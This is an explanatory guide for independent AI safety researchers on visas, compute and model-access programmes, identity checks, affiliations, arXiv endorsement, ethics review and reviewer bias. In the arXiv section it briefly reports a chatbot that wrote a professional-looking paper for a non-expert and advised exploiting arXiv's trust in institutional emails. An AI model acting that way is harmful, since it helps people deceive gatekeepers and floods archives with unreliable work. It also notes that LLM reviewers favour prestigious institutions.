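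If the Canadian is young enough, they can use the Youth Mobility visa to spend two or three years building a record in Britain, then apply for Global Talent without finding an ordinary job. This makes London less risky than it seemed, though they could still be refused the endorsement. They also said they would be happy to stay in Canada and work remotely. That needs no visa, and a US grant for work done entirely in Canada shouldn't be subject to US withholding tax. For a one-year grant, staying in Canada is the sensible default, with short trips to meet collaborators.

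### The same question from India

A 26-year-old researcher from India with a bachelor's degree in computer science, one workshop paper and the same $100,000 grant could not get a TN, which is closed to Indians. An O-1A petition or a Global Talent application, even for exceptional promise, would probably fail. A national interest waiver normally requires a master's degree, or a bachelor's and five years of experience. Indians in that category have waited more than a decade for a green card after filing.

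On paper, the H-1B is the best US route because it depends on the job and the degree and requires no publications. The researcher would need a Model A sponsor that counts as a research organisation, pays the prevailing wage and is willing to file. Few sponsors are likely to meet all these conditions for one junior person. The researcher would also collect the visa abroad, and the $100,000 fee covered such cases. If the states lose in court, the sponsor could face a cost as large as the whole grant.

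A J-1 looks more realistic if a US academic will host the researcher, because India has come off the skills list and a privately funded stay therefore no longer triggers the two-year return rule. A master's degree in Europe or the United States would take longer but open other routes, including the EU hosting agreement and a period of work after graduation. Britain offers two-year visas to Indian graduates aged 18 to 30 without requiring a job offer, but it allots the 3,000 places a year by ballot.

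Staying at home is also harder for the researcher in India than for the Canadian. Lightcone Commons warns applicants that sending a grant to India is close to impossible. The researcher could ask whether a sponsor can hire them through an employer of record in India and pay the grant as a local salary. If the sponsor can't, a researcher who has already won $100,000 may have no lawful way to start work until a host abroad accepts them.

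## Compute accounts and access to models

A researcher in Toronto can rent the same processors as one in Berkeley. Getting them free is harder, because many programmes that give away computing power, or "compute", accept only people affiliated with an institution. Some AI models are also unavailable to ordinary customers at any price.

### Four kinds of compute support

Funders and companies use "compute support" to mean four things. The simplest is money to rent processors from a cloud company, usually by the hour. Most of these processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Another is a compute allocation on a shared cluster, which is a fixed number of GPU-hours on machines owned by someone else, often a government or a university. The researcher gets no cash, and unused hours lapse.

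Usage credit is a balance with a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers spend it by sending requests to the company's models through an API, a connection that lets their own programs use a model. Permission means the company lifts a restriction so that an account can use a model or feature that other customers can't. A researcher can have thousands of dollars in credit and still lack permission to use the model they want to test.

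When a project rents compute with money, the account holder pays for every hour, including hours used by mistake. If a researcher leaves a machine with eight GPUs running over a three-day weekend at $3 per GPU-hour, the bill is $1,728. Under Model A, the sponsor may hold the account and charge the project's fund. If the fund is empty, the sponsor must pay the cloud company itself, so it has good reason to set a spending limit.

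An allocation rarely produces a surprise bill, since the usual penalty for running out of hours is that the work stops. On Britain's public clusters, a project that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. (UKRI is the British government's research funding agency.)

Credit can run out without the researcher noticing. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* tells people on its free tier to register a payment card if they want higher rate limits, though usage is deducted from the credit first. Anyone with a card on file should set a spending cap before the credit runs out. A faulty script that makes ten calls a second at three cents each would spend $1,080 an hour.

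The account holder is also the first to be held responsible for misuse. OpenAI applies the same usage policy to safety researchers as to everyone else, and lets them appeal if they think it suspended them by mistake. Cluster operators also place duties on the award holder. UKRI's *Schedule 1*, the grant terms for the Isambard cluster, requires the award holder to check collaborators before working with them and to address any risks the checks reveal. A sponsor that holds such an award must meet these duties for a researcher whose experiments it may not understand.

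University researchers may never see these terms. Oxford, for example, has its own OpenAI account under enterprise agreements and gives researchers access through it. The University of Oxford's *API access* offers a small free allowance of up to $50 for six months of exploratory use, after which projects have to buy more.

### The bill on a $100,000 grant

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether a small amount of bad training data makes a model deceive its users. The plan is to take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and fine-tune it, or train it further on new data. The model has 32 billion parameters, a moderate size, and each version trains on 50 million tokens (pieces of words). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

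6 × 32 billion × 50 million = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations

A rented data-centre GPU performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. The run therefore takes 24,000 GPU-seconds, or 6.7 GPU-hours. Updating all the parameters requires far more memory than one GPU has, so the researcher rents eight together, and training takes about 50 minutes. Loading the model, saving it and recovering from a crash also take time, so 16 GPU-hours is a safer estimate.

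At $3 per GPU-hour, one run costs only $48. But one run proves little, so the researcher plans 100, with different data, settings and random seeds. Each model needs another eight GPU-hours of testing. The researcher also makes 200,000 calls to a leading commercial model, to compare its behaviour with that of the fine-tuned models and to grade their answers. An average call sends 2,000 tokens and gets 800 back. The prices in the table are round planning assumptions, and actual prices vary a good deal between companies.

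| Item | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1,600 GPU-hours | $3 an hour | $4,800 |
| Testing the fine-tuned models | 800 GPU-hours | $3 an hour | $2,400 |
| Debugging and failed runs | 600 GPU-hours | $3 an hour | $1,800 |
| Tokens sent to the commercial model | 400 million | $5 per million | $2,000 |
| Tokens it returns | 160 million | $25 per million | $4,000 |
| Total | | | $15,000 |

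The experiments cost 15% of the $100,000 grant, or nearly two months of the researcher's funding. With a Model A sponsor that charges 8%, the experiments reduce the salary the grant can support from about $85,460 to about $71,530.

The total cost depends most on how much text the commercial model generates. Many models reason at length before they answer, and companies generally charge for the reasoning. If an average call used 4,000 output tokens instead of 800, the total would more than double to $31,000. Doubling only the GPU price would raise the original total to $24,000. A researcher can save money by testing a few hundred calls first and by using a cheaper model to grade the answers.

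This budget is modest by the standards of AI companies. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science Blog that compute for each researcher on its fellows programme comes to about $15,000 a month. The whole project would cost about as much as one fellow's compute for a month, and a year at the fellows' rate would cost $180,000, nearly twice the grant. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes work that needs frontier models and a lot of compute as "often difficult for independent researchers to explore".

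### Credit from model companies

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in credit, valid for 12 months. That would pay for about 33,000 of the 200,000 calls. Applicants must have "an active affiliation to an academic institution or other research organization", or be non-profits "conducting research activities (not operational support)". OpenAI also checks that the applicant's institution is legitimate, to guard against fraud.

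The words in brackets matter to sponsored researchers. A Model A sponsor does conduct research, at least legally, but a reviewer who looks up a general sponsor may find a website about payroll and bookkeeping and conclude that it provides operational support. An applicant from Rethink Priorities or Convergence Analysis, which do their own research, would have less to explain. A Model C grantee has a weaker claim to any affiliation.

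The requirement fits poorly with the programme's aims. On its application page, OpenAI says it is "especially interested" in researchers with limited financial and institutional resources, and lists alignment and interpretability among its research topics. Yet researchers with no institution, who have the least of both kinds of resources, apparently can't apply.

The credit also comes slowly. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and expects successful applicants to wait another four to six weeks to receive it. Someone who applies just after the December review could be waiting until late April or May. OpenAI ties the credit to the account and institution in the application and won't transfer it to new ones. A researcher whose sponsor closes has to apply again through the next sponsor.

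Anthropic has a similar scheme, the External Researcher Access Program, which its help centre says gives free API credit for "AI safety and alignment research purposes". It does not cover unreleased or experimental models. An earlier version of the application, in Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*, asked first for "Name of research or academic institution". The later form asks about the applicant's team and research topic, and Anthropic describes the programme as a way to "lower the barrier to entry". This suggests that individuals can apply, though Anthropic may still prefer applicants it can look up. Independent researchers can make that easier by linking to their earlier papers and code.

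Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers larger amounts for science, up to $50,000 in credit per project under its AI for Science programme. That is more than three times the cost of the whole example, and the announcement states that "Any researcher is eligible to apply." The programme has mostly supported biology and now covers other scientific fields. A safety project could apply, but Anthropic might reasonably send it to the programme for safety research instead. The same announcement opened 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to research groups, but the applicant must be a principal investigator or equivalent "at an academic or nonprofit research institution". The head of a project at a research charity might qualify as an equivalent, but a researcher on a direct grant would not.

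OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which opened for applications in November 2026, offers three free subscriptions for up to a year. Only faculty members and postdoctoral researchers at academic institutions who have published in the past three years are eligible, so a fiscal sponsor cannot help an independent researcher qualify.

### Public clusters

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme that gives researchers access to computers, models and data from government agencies and companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, counts over 800 research projects since the pilot began in 2024. In September 2026 it announced a permanent operations centre for the programme.

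According to a presentation by the NAIRR Pilot (2025), everyone on a project must work "via an eligible organization physically based in the U.S." US citizenship is not generally required. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a call from the supercomputing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, lists non-profits among the eligible institutions and AI safety among the focus areas. ALCF considers only applications from an institutional email address, so it won't review an application from a researcher who has only a personal account such as Gmail.

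A Model A researcher at a US charity can probably satisfy these rules, provided the charity gives them an email address. The programme's website will then show the charity's name beside the researcher's. Some of the computers have their own rules, which the researcher should check before planning to use one. Projects last 12 months, which suits a one-year grant. Under the ALCF call, applications received by the 15th get a decision by the end of the month. The call's wording seems to exclude a sponsored researcher who works from Berlin, because it is for "US-based researchers" as well as US institutions.

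Britain has two public AI clusters, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. The easiest way to get access is UKRI's Gateway route, which awards up to 10,000 GPU-hours. That is more than three times the 3,000 in the example and would cost $30,000 at the assumed price. The project must use the hours within three months, so using the full award would mean running between four and five GPUs continuously. The 100 fine-tuning runs would fit easily if the researcher prepared the data beforehand.

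UKRI describes the route as serving "academia, commercial and individual research", but the project lead "must have a contract" with an organisation, and that contract must last longer than the project. Gmail addresses are again unacceptable. Under its guidance, UKRI accepts charities, non-profits, research bodies and UK-registered businesses of any size. A US sponsor fits none of these categories unless it has a British branch. A British charity that employs the researcher should qualify.

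An independent researcher in Britain could also register a company and sign a contract with it. But UKRI's guidance reserves fundamental research for research organisations, so the company would have to propose something like a feasibility study or industrial research. It would also have to share the cost, since the free compute may make up at most 70% of the eligible costs of a small company's feasibility study. If the 10,000 GPU-hours count as $30,000, the project must cost at least $42,857, and the company has to cover the other $12,857. Two months of the researcher's grant-funded pay would be enough, if UKRI accepts it as an eligible cost.

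Other British schemes are less suitable. A route for small businesses offers 20,000 GPU-hours, but UKRI intends it for AI products heading to market. In July 2026 the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized businesses up to £400,000 each in cloud credit, with applications open for one week.

### Open models, hubs and the Alignment Project

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) has the lightest requirements of these programmes. It runs large open-weight models on its own computers and lets researchers examine and change what happens inside them, which commercial APIs don't allow. NDIF's *Get Started* describes all its models as "open for public use", and anyone can register for a free key. An independent researcher studying how models represent lies could do much of the work at no cost. However, NDIF hosts only a set list of models, including versions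 of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. A researcher who has fine-tuned their own model will usually still need to rent computing power to run it.

The Foresight Institute's nodes offer access to private clusters and take applications "from individuals, teams, and organizations". When the nodes launched, Foresight Institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* also invited people to apply for free compute without becoming grantees. The latest call has closed, and reviews take about three months. Foresight requires the people it funds to publish their code, data and results openly, so it is poorly suited to funding research that may uncover a dangerous technique.

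The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, combined grants with cloud and API credit. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) defines affiliation as "an employment contract with the host organisation" for the length of the funding. The fund still welcomes independent researchers, but expects that they will "usually be paired with a sponsoring organisation", which receives and manages the grant.

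The two statements are consistent if the sponsor employs the researcher. A Model C grantee couldn't be the lead applicant but could work on someone else's project, because collaborators may be individual consultants. In that case the host bears "the risks and responsibilities around their chosen collaborators".

The host also needs cash reserves, because the fund normally pays monthly in arrears. The fund ends the agreement if the lead applicant changes university partway through, and would presumably do the same if they changed fiscal sponsor. These terms do not currently affect new applicants, because *The Alignment Project*, run by the UK AI Security Institute, is closed to applications. The institute thought it unlikely that it would run a similar programme in 2026.

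| Programme | What it gives | Status for an unaffiliated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access | Up to $1,000 in credit | Through a sponsor that does research |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access | API credit for safety research | Apparently open to individuals |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credit | Open to individuals, for scientific projects |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Three subscriptions | Closed |
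| NAIRR | Time on US computers, models, data | Through a US sponsor |
| UKRI Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | Through a UK employer, or perhaps one's own company |
| NDIF | Free use of open-weight models | Open to individuals |
| Alignment Project | Grant, cloud and API credit | Through a sponsor, but closed to new applicants |
| Foresight nodes | Private clusters, office space, grants | Open to individuals, though the last call has closed |

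The $100,000 researcher in the United States could sensibly apply for Anthropic's credit and register with NDIF straight away, then ask the sponsor, if there is one, about NAIRR. The grant should still include the full $15,000, because none of this support is certain to arrive before the work starts.

### Identity checks

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that access to some future models might require "Verified Organisation" status (Singh, 2025, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*). OpenAI wanted to reduce unsafe uses while keeping its models widely available. The check involves a government ID from a country that OpenAI supports, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days.

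A researcher doesn't need a sponsor to pass OpenAI's organisation verification, because an "organisation" on its platform is a kind of account that can belong to one person without a company or charity. OpenAI warns that some organisations won't qualify, and passing doesn't guarantee access. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, verification is only one part of eligibility, and approval for one organisation or product may not carry over to another.

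The 90-day rule can cause problems for people who have both a personal and a business account. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a user had verified a personal account and then couldn't verify the business account, which mattered more. Someone replied that the user would need to use another ID or wait 90 days. A researcher who verifies a personal account in January and joins a sponsor in February could have the same problem, unless somebody else at the sponsor verifies its account. Deciding which account will run the experiments before verifying either one can help avoid this.

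By April 2026, Anthropic had also begun asking some users for a government ID, according to the blog post *Anthropic Now Asks Some Users for a Government ID* (2026). For most researchers, such a check takes a few minutes. It is a bigger obstacle for those from countries whose documents a company doesn't accept, and for those who would rather not attach their legal name to thousands of prompts designed to make a model misbehave.

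### Permission for sensitive work

Companies have stricter checks for access to capabilities that could help someone break into computers or make a biological weapon. The same knowledge helps defenders and attackers, so a company that blocks every dangerous question also blocks people trying to prevent harm. The company can give some of them access by checking who is asking.

For computer security work, individuals can still get more than standard access through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme if they pass a government ID check and "know your customer" checks of the kind banks use. Since 1 September 2026, members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who don't can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access. Organisations apply separately and must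 describe their professional use. OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that these measures won't prevent all misuse.

Access for biology research is much harder to get for a researcher working alone. The application for OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks the customer to warrant that it has misconduct policies, a channel for reporting problems and a named person in charge of insider threats. It also asks for controls such as regular access reviews and "separation of duties for privileged roles". The customer must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. A lone researcher can write a misconduct policy but has nobody to share duties with and can't receive anonymous reports about their own behaviour.

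Anthropic's strongest public models, the Claude Fable series, block professional questions about biology and drug development. The company is working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants.

Most safety research doesn't need special access to models. A researcher testing whether bad data makes a model deceptive can do all the work with an open-weight model and an ordinary account. Access restrictions matter for studies such as measuring how much a leading model would help a novice grow a dangerous virus. On a public account, such a study might measure only how well the company's filter works.

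### Whether a sponsor's name is enough

A fiscal sponsor's name makes no difference to an identity check, which depends on whether the researcher has an acceptable passport. For programmes that require an institution, the employment contract matters more than the sponsor's name, so Model A usually meets the requirement and Model C often doesn't.

For the biology programme, a sponsor can sign the application only if it has the required controls. A small charity that houses 30 unrelated projects may have nobody who reviews access to AI models, let alone someone who could spot an insider threat. It could appoint a reviewer and write the policies, but that is a lot of work for a single project with an $8,000 fee. The charity would also be making promises on behalf of a researcher who may work alone, at home, in another state. Under Model C, it would have even less basis for those promises.

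A cautious sponsor will probably decline. The researcher would then do better to find a university laboratory or an evaluation group that already has access. The laboratory would hold the account and supervise its use, and the sponsor could still pay the researcher's salary. The parties need a written agreement about who may see the results, because the laboratory's promises to OpenAI will also apply to the researcher.

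## Institutional affiliation and credibility

Near the end of the year, the researcher in the example has a paper to publish, and the submission form has a field for the author's institution. Most journals and AI conferences accept "Independent researcher" as an answer. Many people would still like to list an institution, and there are ways to get an affiliation other than being employed.

An affiliation can give a researcher access to resources such as an ethics board or a library, and it can make strangers take the work more seriously. Some affiliations provide only one of these benefits. For example, a fiscal sponsor that no reviewer has heard of can sign a contract for confidential data, while a well-known professor's lab may let a researcher use its name without giving them library access.

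### What the name vouches for

A university that employs a researcher has usually chosen them over other applicants, and someone there supervises them. Readers who suspect them of inventing results can complain to the university, which can investigate. None of this means that anyone has checked a particular paper.

A researcher employed by a fiscal sponsor has an equally real job, and the project pays for the affiliation through the sponsor's fee. But the sponsor accepts a project because the work is charitable and the budget makes sense, and it can check both without having anyone on staff who could find a mistake in the experiments.

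Visiting researchers work at an institution for a fixed period, usually because somebody there wants to work with them. Some universities charge visitors a fee, while others give them a free desk. IAIFI, a Boston-area institute for AI and physics, offers a looser affiliation. It expects its affiliates to take part in the life of the institute, gives them most of a member's privileges, and mostly restricts the title to people who live nearby. Outsiders can work on its projects without the title. Readers can infer from such a title that people at the institute know the researcher and expect to see them there.

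Fellows of a research programme, such as MATS or Anthropic's fellows programme, get a mentor and a stipend for several months. The people who select them know the field, so among AI safety researchers a fellowship may count for more than a job at an ordinary university. The affiliation is temporary, so a paper started six months after leaving MATS is not a MATS paper, although the author can mention the fellowship in a biography.

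The weakest form of affiliation is informal permission to use an institution's name. A professor, or a friend who runs a small charity, tells the researcher to list their institution, with no contract, fee or duty involved. This shows little more than that person's good opinion of the researcher. The institution may not know about the arrangement, since professors can't normally grant university titles informally. If a paper causes trouble and the university denies any connection, the researcher will look worse than if they had been listed as "Independent researcher".

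### Virtual institutes

A virtual institute is an organisation of scholars that has no campus and lets members use its name on their work. The best known was the Ronin Institute, a New Jersey charity incorporated in 2012. It dissolved in September 2024 and shut down its email, website and Slack workspace, so messages sent to Ronin addresses on old papers presumably went unanswered.

Former members of the original Ronin Institute founded the Ronin Institute for Independent Scholarship 2.0 (RIIS 2.0) in California in April 2025. RIIS 2.0 bought the original institute's web address but is legally a new organization, and it tells former members not to list the original institute as a current affiliation. To join RIIS 2.0, they have to apply like anyone else.

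Applicants need the equivalent of at least one year of university study and a good-faith intention to do scholarly work. They attend an event, and at least two members consider their application. Applicants should receive an answer within about 60 days. Once accepted, fellows pay $100 a year, or 0.1% of the grant in the example. They get a vote, an email address, a directory entry and the use of the organisation's name. Volunteers run the whole organisation.

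RIIS 2.0 doesn't fund, supervise or review its fellows' research, and it doesn't currently administer grants. Under its *Affiliation Agreement* (2026), fellows break the code of conduct if they present RIIS 2.0 as having approved or overseen their research. Readers who see the affiliation on a paper can infer only that the author attended a meeting, passed a light check and paid dues.

The status of IGDORE, the Institute for Globally Distributed Open Research and Education, is less clear. IGDORE promotes open research and expects its affiliates to follow a code of research conduct, so an affiliation gives readers slightly more assurance than an institution's name alone. But in *And what is happening at IGDORE?*, Di Maio (2025) told a mailing list for independent scholars that the founder had left the board and a director had also left. Di Maio was an affiliate with no inside knowledge, who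 suspected a campaign against independent scholarship but offered no evidence of one. The post doesn't show that IGDORE has closed. An applicant should confirm that IGDORE still responds to inquiries before listing it as an affiliation on a paper.

Theiss Research, a Californian charity, differs in that its main business is administering grants for scientists without a university affiliation. Like a fiscal sponsor, it takes a share of each grant, so it costs far more than $100 but also does far more. Researchers should ask what share it currently takes and whether it is willing to administer private AI safety grants, since this sort of institute is most useful for government grants.

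Other organisations offer an affiliation and little else. The National Coalition of Independent Scholars turns away tenured academics and admits people who are active in peer-reviewed research, according to its *Membership Levels & Qualifications*, so membership suggests a publication record. ICSAC's *Join the Institute* advertises a paid affiliation to any researcher with an ORCID iD. Anybody can register for this free identification number in a few minutes, so the affiliation guarantees almost nothing about the researcher.

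### Posting a paper on arXiv

AI researchers usually publish first on arXiv, a free online archive of papers that may not have been peer reviewed. New authors need an endorsement, a statement from an established arXiv author that the newcomer belongs in the field.

Until January 2026, an email address from a reputable university or research institution was enough to submit to arXiv without an endorser. Since 21 January, first-time submitters have needed an endorser whatever their address, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The astronomer Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from submitting rubbish, much of it written with AI.

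The old rule had become easy to exploit. Data & Society describes a chatbot that produced a professional-looking paper in under five minutes for someone with no expertise, then advised them to register on arXiv with an institutional email because the site treated affiliation as a sign of credibility.

Institutional addresses still help people who have already published. According to *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's guidance for mathematicians, arXiv automatically endorses authors who have an institutional email address and have claimed an earlier paper that a co-author submitted. A new email address from a sponsor therefore meets only one of the two requirements.

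The easiest solution is to have a co-author who already posts on arXiv submit the paper, because only the submitter needs an endorsement. The researcher can then claim the paper as their own, which meets the other half of the condition for future submissions. Someone working alone has to find an endorser, preferably a person who knows them and their subject. arXiv lets users look up which of a paper's authors can endorse, and asks users not to write to many people at once. Endorsers only have to check that the work suits the field and that its author knows the basics, not that the work is correct.

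Some endorsers ask for more. Monperrus, who receives many requests from strangers, requires applicants to pass three steps, starting with a LinkedIn profile with a verified identity. Most people with a passport can easily meet this requirement, but it doesn't work for someone who wants to publish under a pseudonym, as many contributors to AI safety forums do.

arXiv's endorsement rule shuts out some people with serious work. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes disclosing a disability, asking arXiv for an accommodation and being told "we cannot make exceptions". The letter gives one side of the dispute and little evidence of how often this happens. But a rule that depends on knowing an established author is hardest on people who live far from research centres or find it difficult to approach strangers.

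*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that arXiv would limit everyone, regardless of affiliation, to submitting two papers a month, after it received 40,363 papers in September, twice as many as two years earlier. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies to the person who submits and not to every author. It won't affect someone who writes one paper a year.

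The other restriction matters more in AI governance. arXiv's computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, as HKUST Library explains. The rule applies to professors and independent researchers alike, so neither can post an argument for a new testing law there first.

### Conference accounts

The main machine learning conferences handle submissions through a website called OpenReview, where every author needs a profile. OpenReview activates a profile automatically if the author registers with an institutional email address that it recognises. Otherwise a moderator has to approve it, which can take up to two weeks. A researcher without a recognised address who registers the night before a deadline may therefore miss it and have to wait a year for that conference's next one.

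A sponsor's email address may not save time if OpenReview doesn't recognize the sponsor. Profiles also ask for an employment history, which conferences use to keep colleagues from reviewing each other's papers. A sponsored researcher should list the sponsor there even if the paper gives no institution.

### Studies with people in them

An independent researcher who wants 300 volunteers to judge which of an AI model's answers are lies may need approval from an institutional review board (IRB). In the United States, these boards check such studies for risks to participants. Federal rules require this review for government-funded research, and most universities require it for all their staff. An independent researcher with a private grant usually has no legal duty to get it, though some states have their own rules. But many journals require it, and NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences,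 asks authors whether they obtained it.

University employees submit studies to their university's review board. Visiting researchers can often do the same if a member of staff agrees to lead the study and take responsibility for it. RIIS 2.0 has no board and leaves its fellows to find one. Few fiscal sponsors have one either, since most of their projects never need one.

Commercial ethics boards will review a study for anyone who pays, and they commonly charge from around $1,000 to several thousand dollars. If a study pays 300 volunteers $5 each, a $2,500 review costs more than the $1,500 paid to participants. Low-risk surveys often qualify for an exemption, which is quicker and cheaper, but someone other than the researcher should decide whether the study qualifies. Researchers should arrange the review or exemption before the experiment, because boards don't normally approve a study afterward.

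Under Model A, the study legally belongs to the sponsor. If a participant complains that nobody warned them about disturbing material, the complaint will go to the sponsor, a charity that may not have known the study existed, so a sensible sponsor will want to see the board's letter first.

### Libraries, data and closed grants

University employees can read almost any journal, and visiting scholars usually can while they hold the title. RIIS 2.0 offers no library access because it can't afford it. This is a minor loss in AI, where most papers are free online, but more of a nuisance for someone who studies persuasion or liability and needs psychology or law journals. Many public universities let members of the public use their collections on site, and authors often send a copy of a paper on request.

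Asking for unpublished data is harder. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) describes an earlier field experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues emailed academics to request paywalled articles and datasets. Signals of the sender's race affected who received articles, while the sender's institution played a larger part in who received datasets. That seems partly reasonable, because an institution can be held to a promise about how it stores the data, but it disadvantages careful researchers who have no institution.

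AI assistants may be less selective about whose requests they grant. AlDahoul and colleagues asked five language models to play a professor answering such emails, and in a pilot every model granted every request. The pilot varied the senders' countries but not their institutions, so it can't show how the models would treat a sender with no institution.

Owners of sensitive datasets often want an institution to sign a contract and accept liability for leaks. A Model A sponsor can sign as the employer if it is willing to take the risk, but a virtual institute that doesn't supervise research has no reason to sign.

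Grants that exclude individuals work similarly, though a willing sponsor is easier to find. Private funders usually accept a fiscal sponsor, but US government agencies expect much more. In AstroBetter's *Ditching high overhead and running your own research institute* (2021), an astronomer describes founding a non-profit and waiting more than 20 years to work there full-time. The astronomer found the paperwork for accepting NASA or National Science Foundation money intimidating, especially negotiating an overhead rate, the percentage added to a budget for facilities and support staff. Universities typically charge 50% or more, compared with a fiscal sponsor's 10%, though they also provide a building.

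| Tie to an institution | Ethics board | Journal library | Signing for data or a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| University employee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fiscal sponsor's employee | Usually a commercial one, for a fee | Rarely | Yes, if the sponsor agrees |
| Visiting researcher | Often, if a staff member leads the study | Usually | Usually through a staff member |
| Programme fellow | Depends on the mentor's institution | Depends on the mentor's institution | Rarely |
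| Fellow of RIIS 2.0 | No | No | No |
| Name by courtesy | No | No | No |

A courtesy name is no help with free compute programmes or visas either.

### What reviewers do with a famous name

Reviewers know who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports the results of an experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. The organisers split the reviewers at random into a single-blind group and a double-blind group, and gave each of about 500 papers to two reviewers from each group.

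The reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from top universities and companies. Because these papers may simply have been better, the analysis used the blind reviewers' scores to measure quality. Among papers of equal measured quality, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10.

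Multiplying a paper's odds of a recommendation by some factor raises its chance by less than that factor. A paper with a 25% chance has odds of 1 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 1.58 raises the chance to about 35%, and multiplying them by 2.10 raises it to about 41%. Either increase is still a considerable advantage for the same paper.

Because the analysis estimated these effects together, the institution seems to have an effect separate from the author's fame. But the analysis compared top institutions with all others, which were mostly ordinary universities and companies. It doesn't show how much an unaffiliated researcher would gain by replacing "Independent researcher" with the name of a small charity.

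A 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues, *Nobel and novice*, isolated the effect of an author's fame more cleanly. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper that Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, had written with Sabiou Inoua, a little-known research associate. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw neither name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

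Both men worked at Chapman University, so a difference in affiliation can't explain the gap. Fame may not explain all of it either, because their names may have suggested different origins to some reviewers. Sharing an employer with a Nobel laureate evidently did little for Inoua, whose paper did worse with his name on it than with no name. Unknown researchers have good reason to prefer double-blind venues, which include the biggest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

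### When the reviewer is a language model

Reviewers increasingly use AI to help write their reports. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that language models may have substantially changed up to 17% of the sentences in reviews at top computer science conferences. It therefore matters whether the models favor papers from prestigious institutions, as human reviewers do.

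Howell and colleagues took ten papers from the journal *PNAS* and replaced their real authors with invented ones at Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged every combination of paper, name and university 50 times, first as an editor and then as a reviewer. With 40 names, that made 80,000 judgments for each of five questions, plus some of anonymous versions for comparison.

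Affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. It also raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The effect on the editor's decision to reject a paper without review was too small to distinguish from chance.

The model recommended rejection 1.7 percentage points more often when it couldn't see an author. Even with the half-point penalty, an author at Bridgewater State did better than an anonymous one, whereas Inoua did worse when named. The experiment didn't include authors without an institution, who might have done worse than either.

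These papers had already passed review at a leading journal, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for borderline papers. Their model also dates from 2024 and is far weaker than those reviewers can use now, but other models have shown the same preference. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) varied the author details on machine learning papers and consistently found a strong bias towards highly ranked institutions. An author's seniority and publication record also made a difference, potentially enough to change the decision on a borderline paper. The bias was stronger in the probabilities the models gave to each possible score than in their final scores.

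Hiding the names is probably a better remedy than telling the model to be fair, because such instructions have had unreliable effects, but it doesn't always work. Before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who had written six of the ten papers without internet access, because early versions or press coverage had appeared in its training data. A model may also easily recognise a safety researcher who discusses a project on a public forum for months before submitting it, which could help a researcher who is well liked there.

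### Whether a sponsor's reputation rubs off

Fiscal sponsors sometimes say that a reputable sponsor makes a project more credible. This is likely to be true with funders. A foundation that has already paid Ashgro for several projects knows that it will receive the accounts and that someone will notice if the money is misspent, so the researcher's own bookkeeping record no longer matters much.

Sponsorship is poor evidence that a project's research is sound. A sponsor with 600 projects can't judge whether an experiment on deceptive models has the right controls, and it isn't legally required to. Acceptance by a more selective sponsor, such as Rethink Priorities, does provide some information, but a team can be well organised and likely to raise money and still reach the wrong conclusions.

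A sponsor's name can mislead readers most when the sponsor is known for its own research. If a sponsored researcher writes "Rethink Priorities" under the title, a reader may reasonably assume that its staff discussed the draft and endorse the conclusions, when they may never have seen it. A sponsor whose name suggests administrative services causes less confusion but also adds less credibility.

The case is harder when two researchers with the same sponsor test each other's findings. Suppose one reports that a method detects lying models, and the other repeats the experiment and agrees. They may never have met, but both papers list the same institution, so the second looks like an in-house check. Elizabeth's point about sister projects also applies here. Leaving out the sponsor's name would hide a connection that readers might want to know about.

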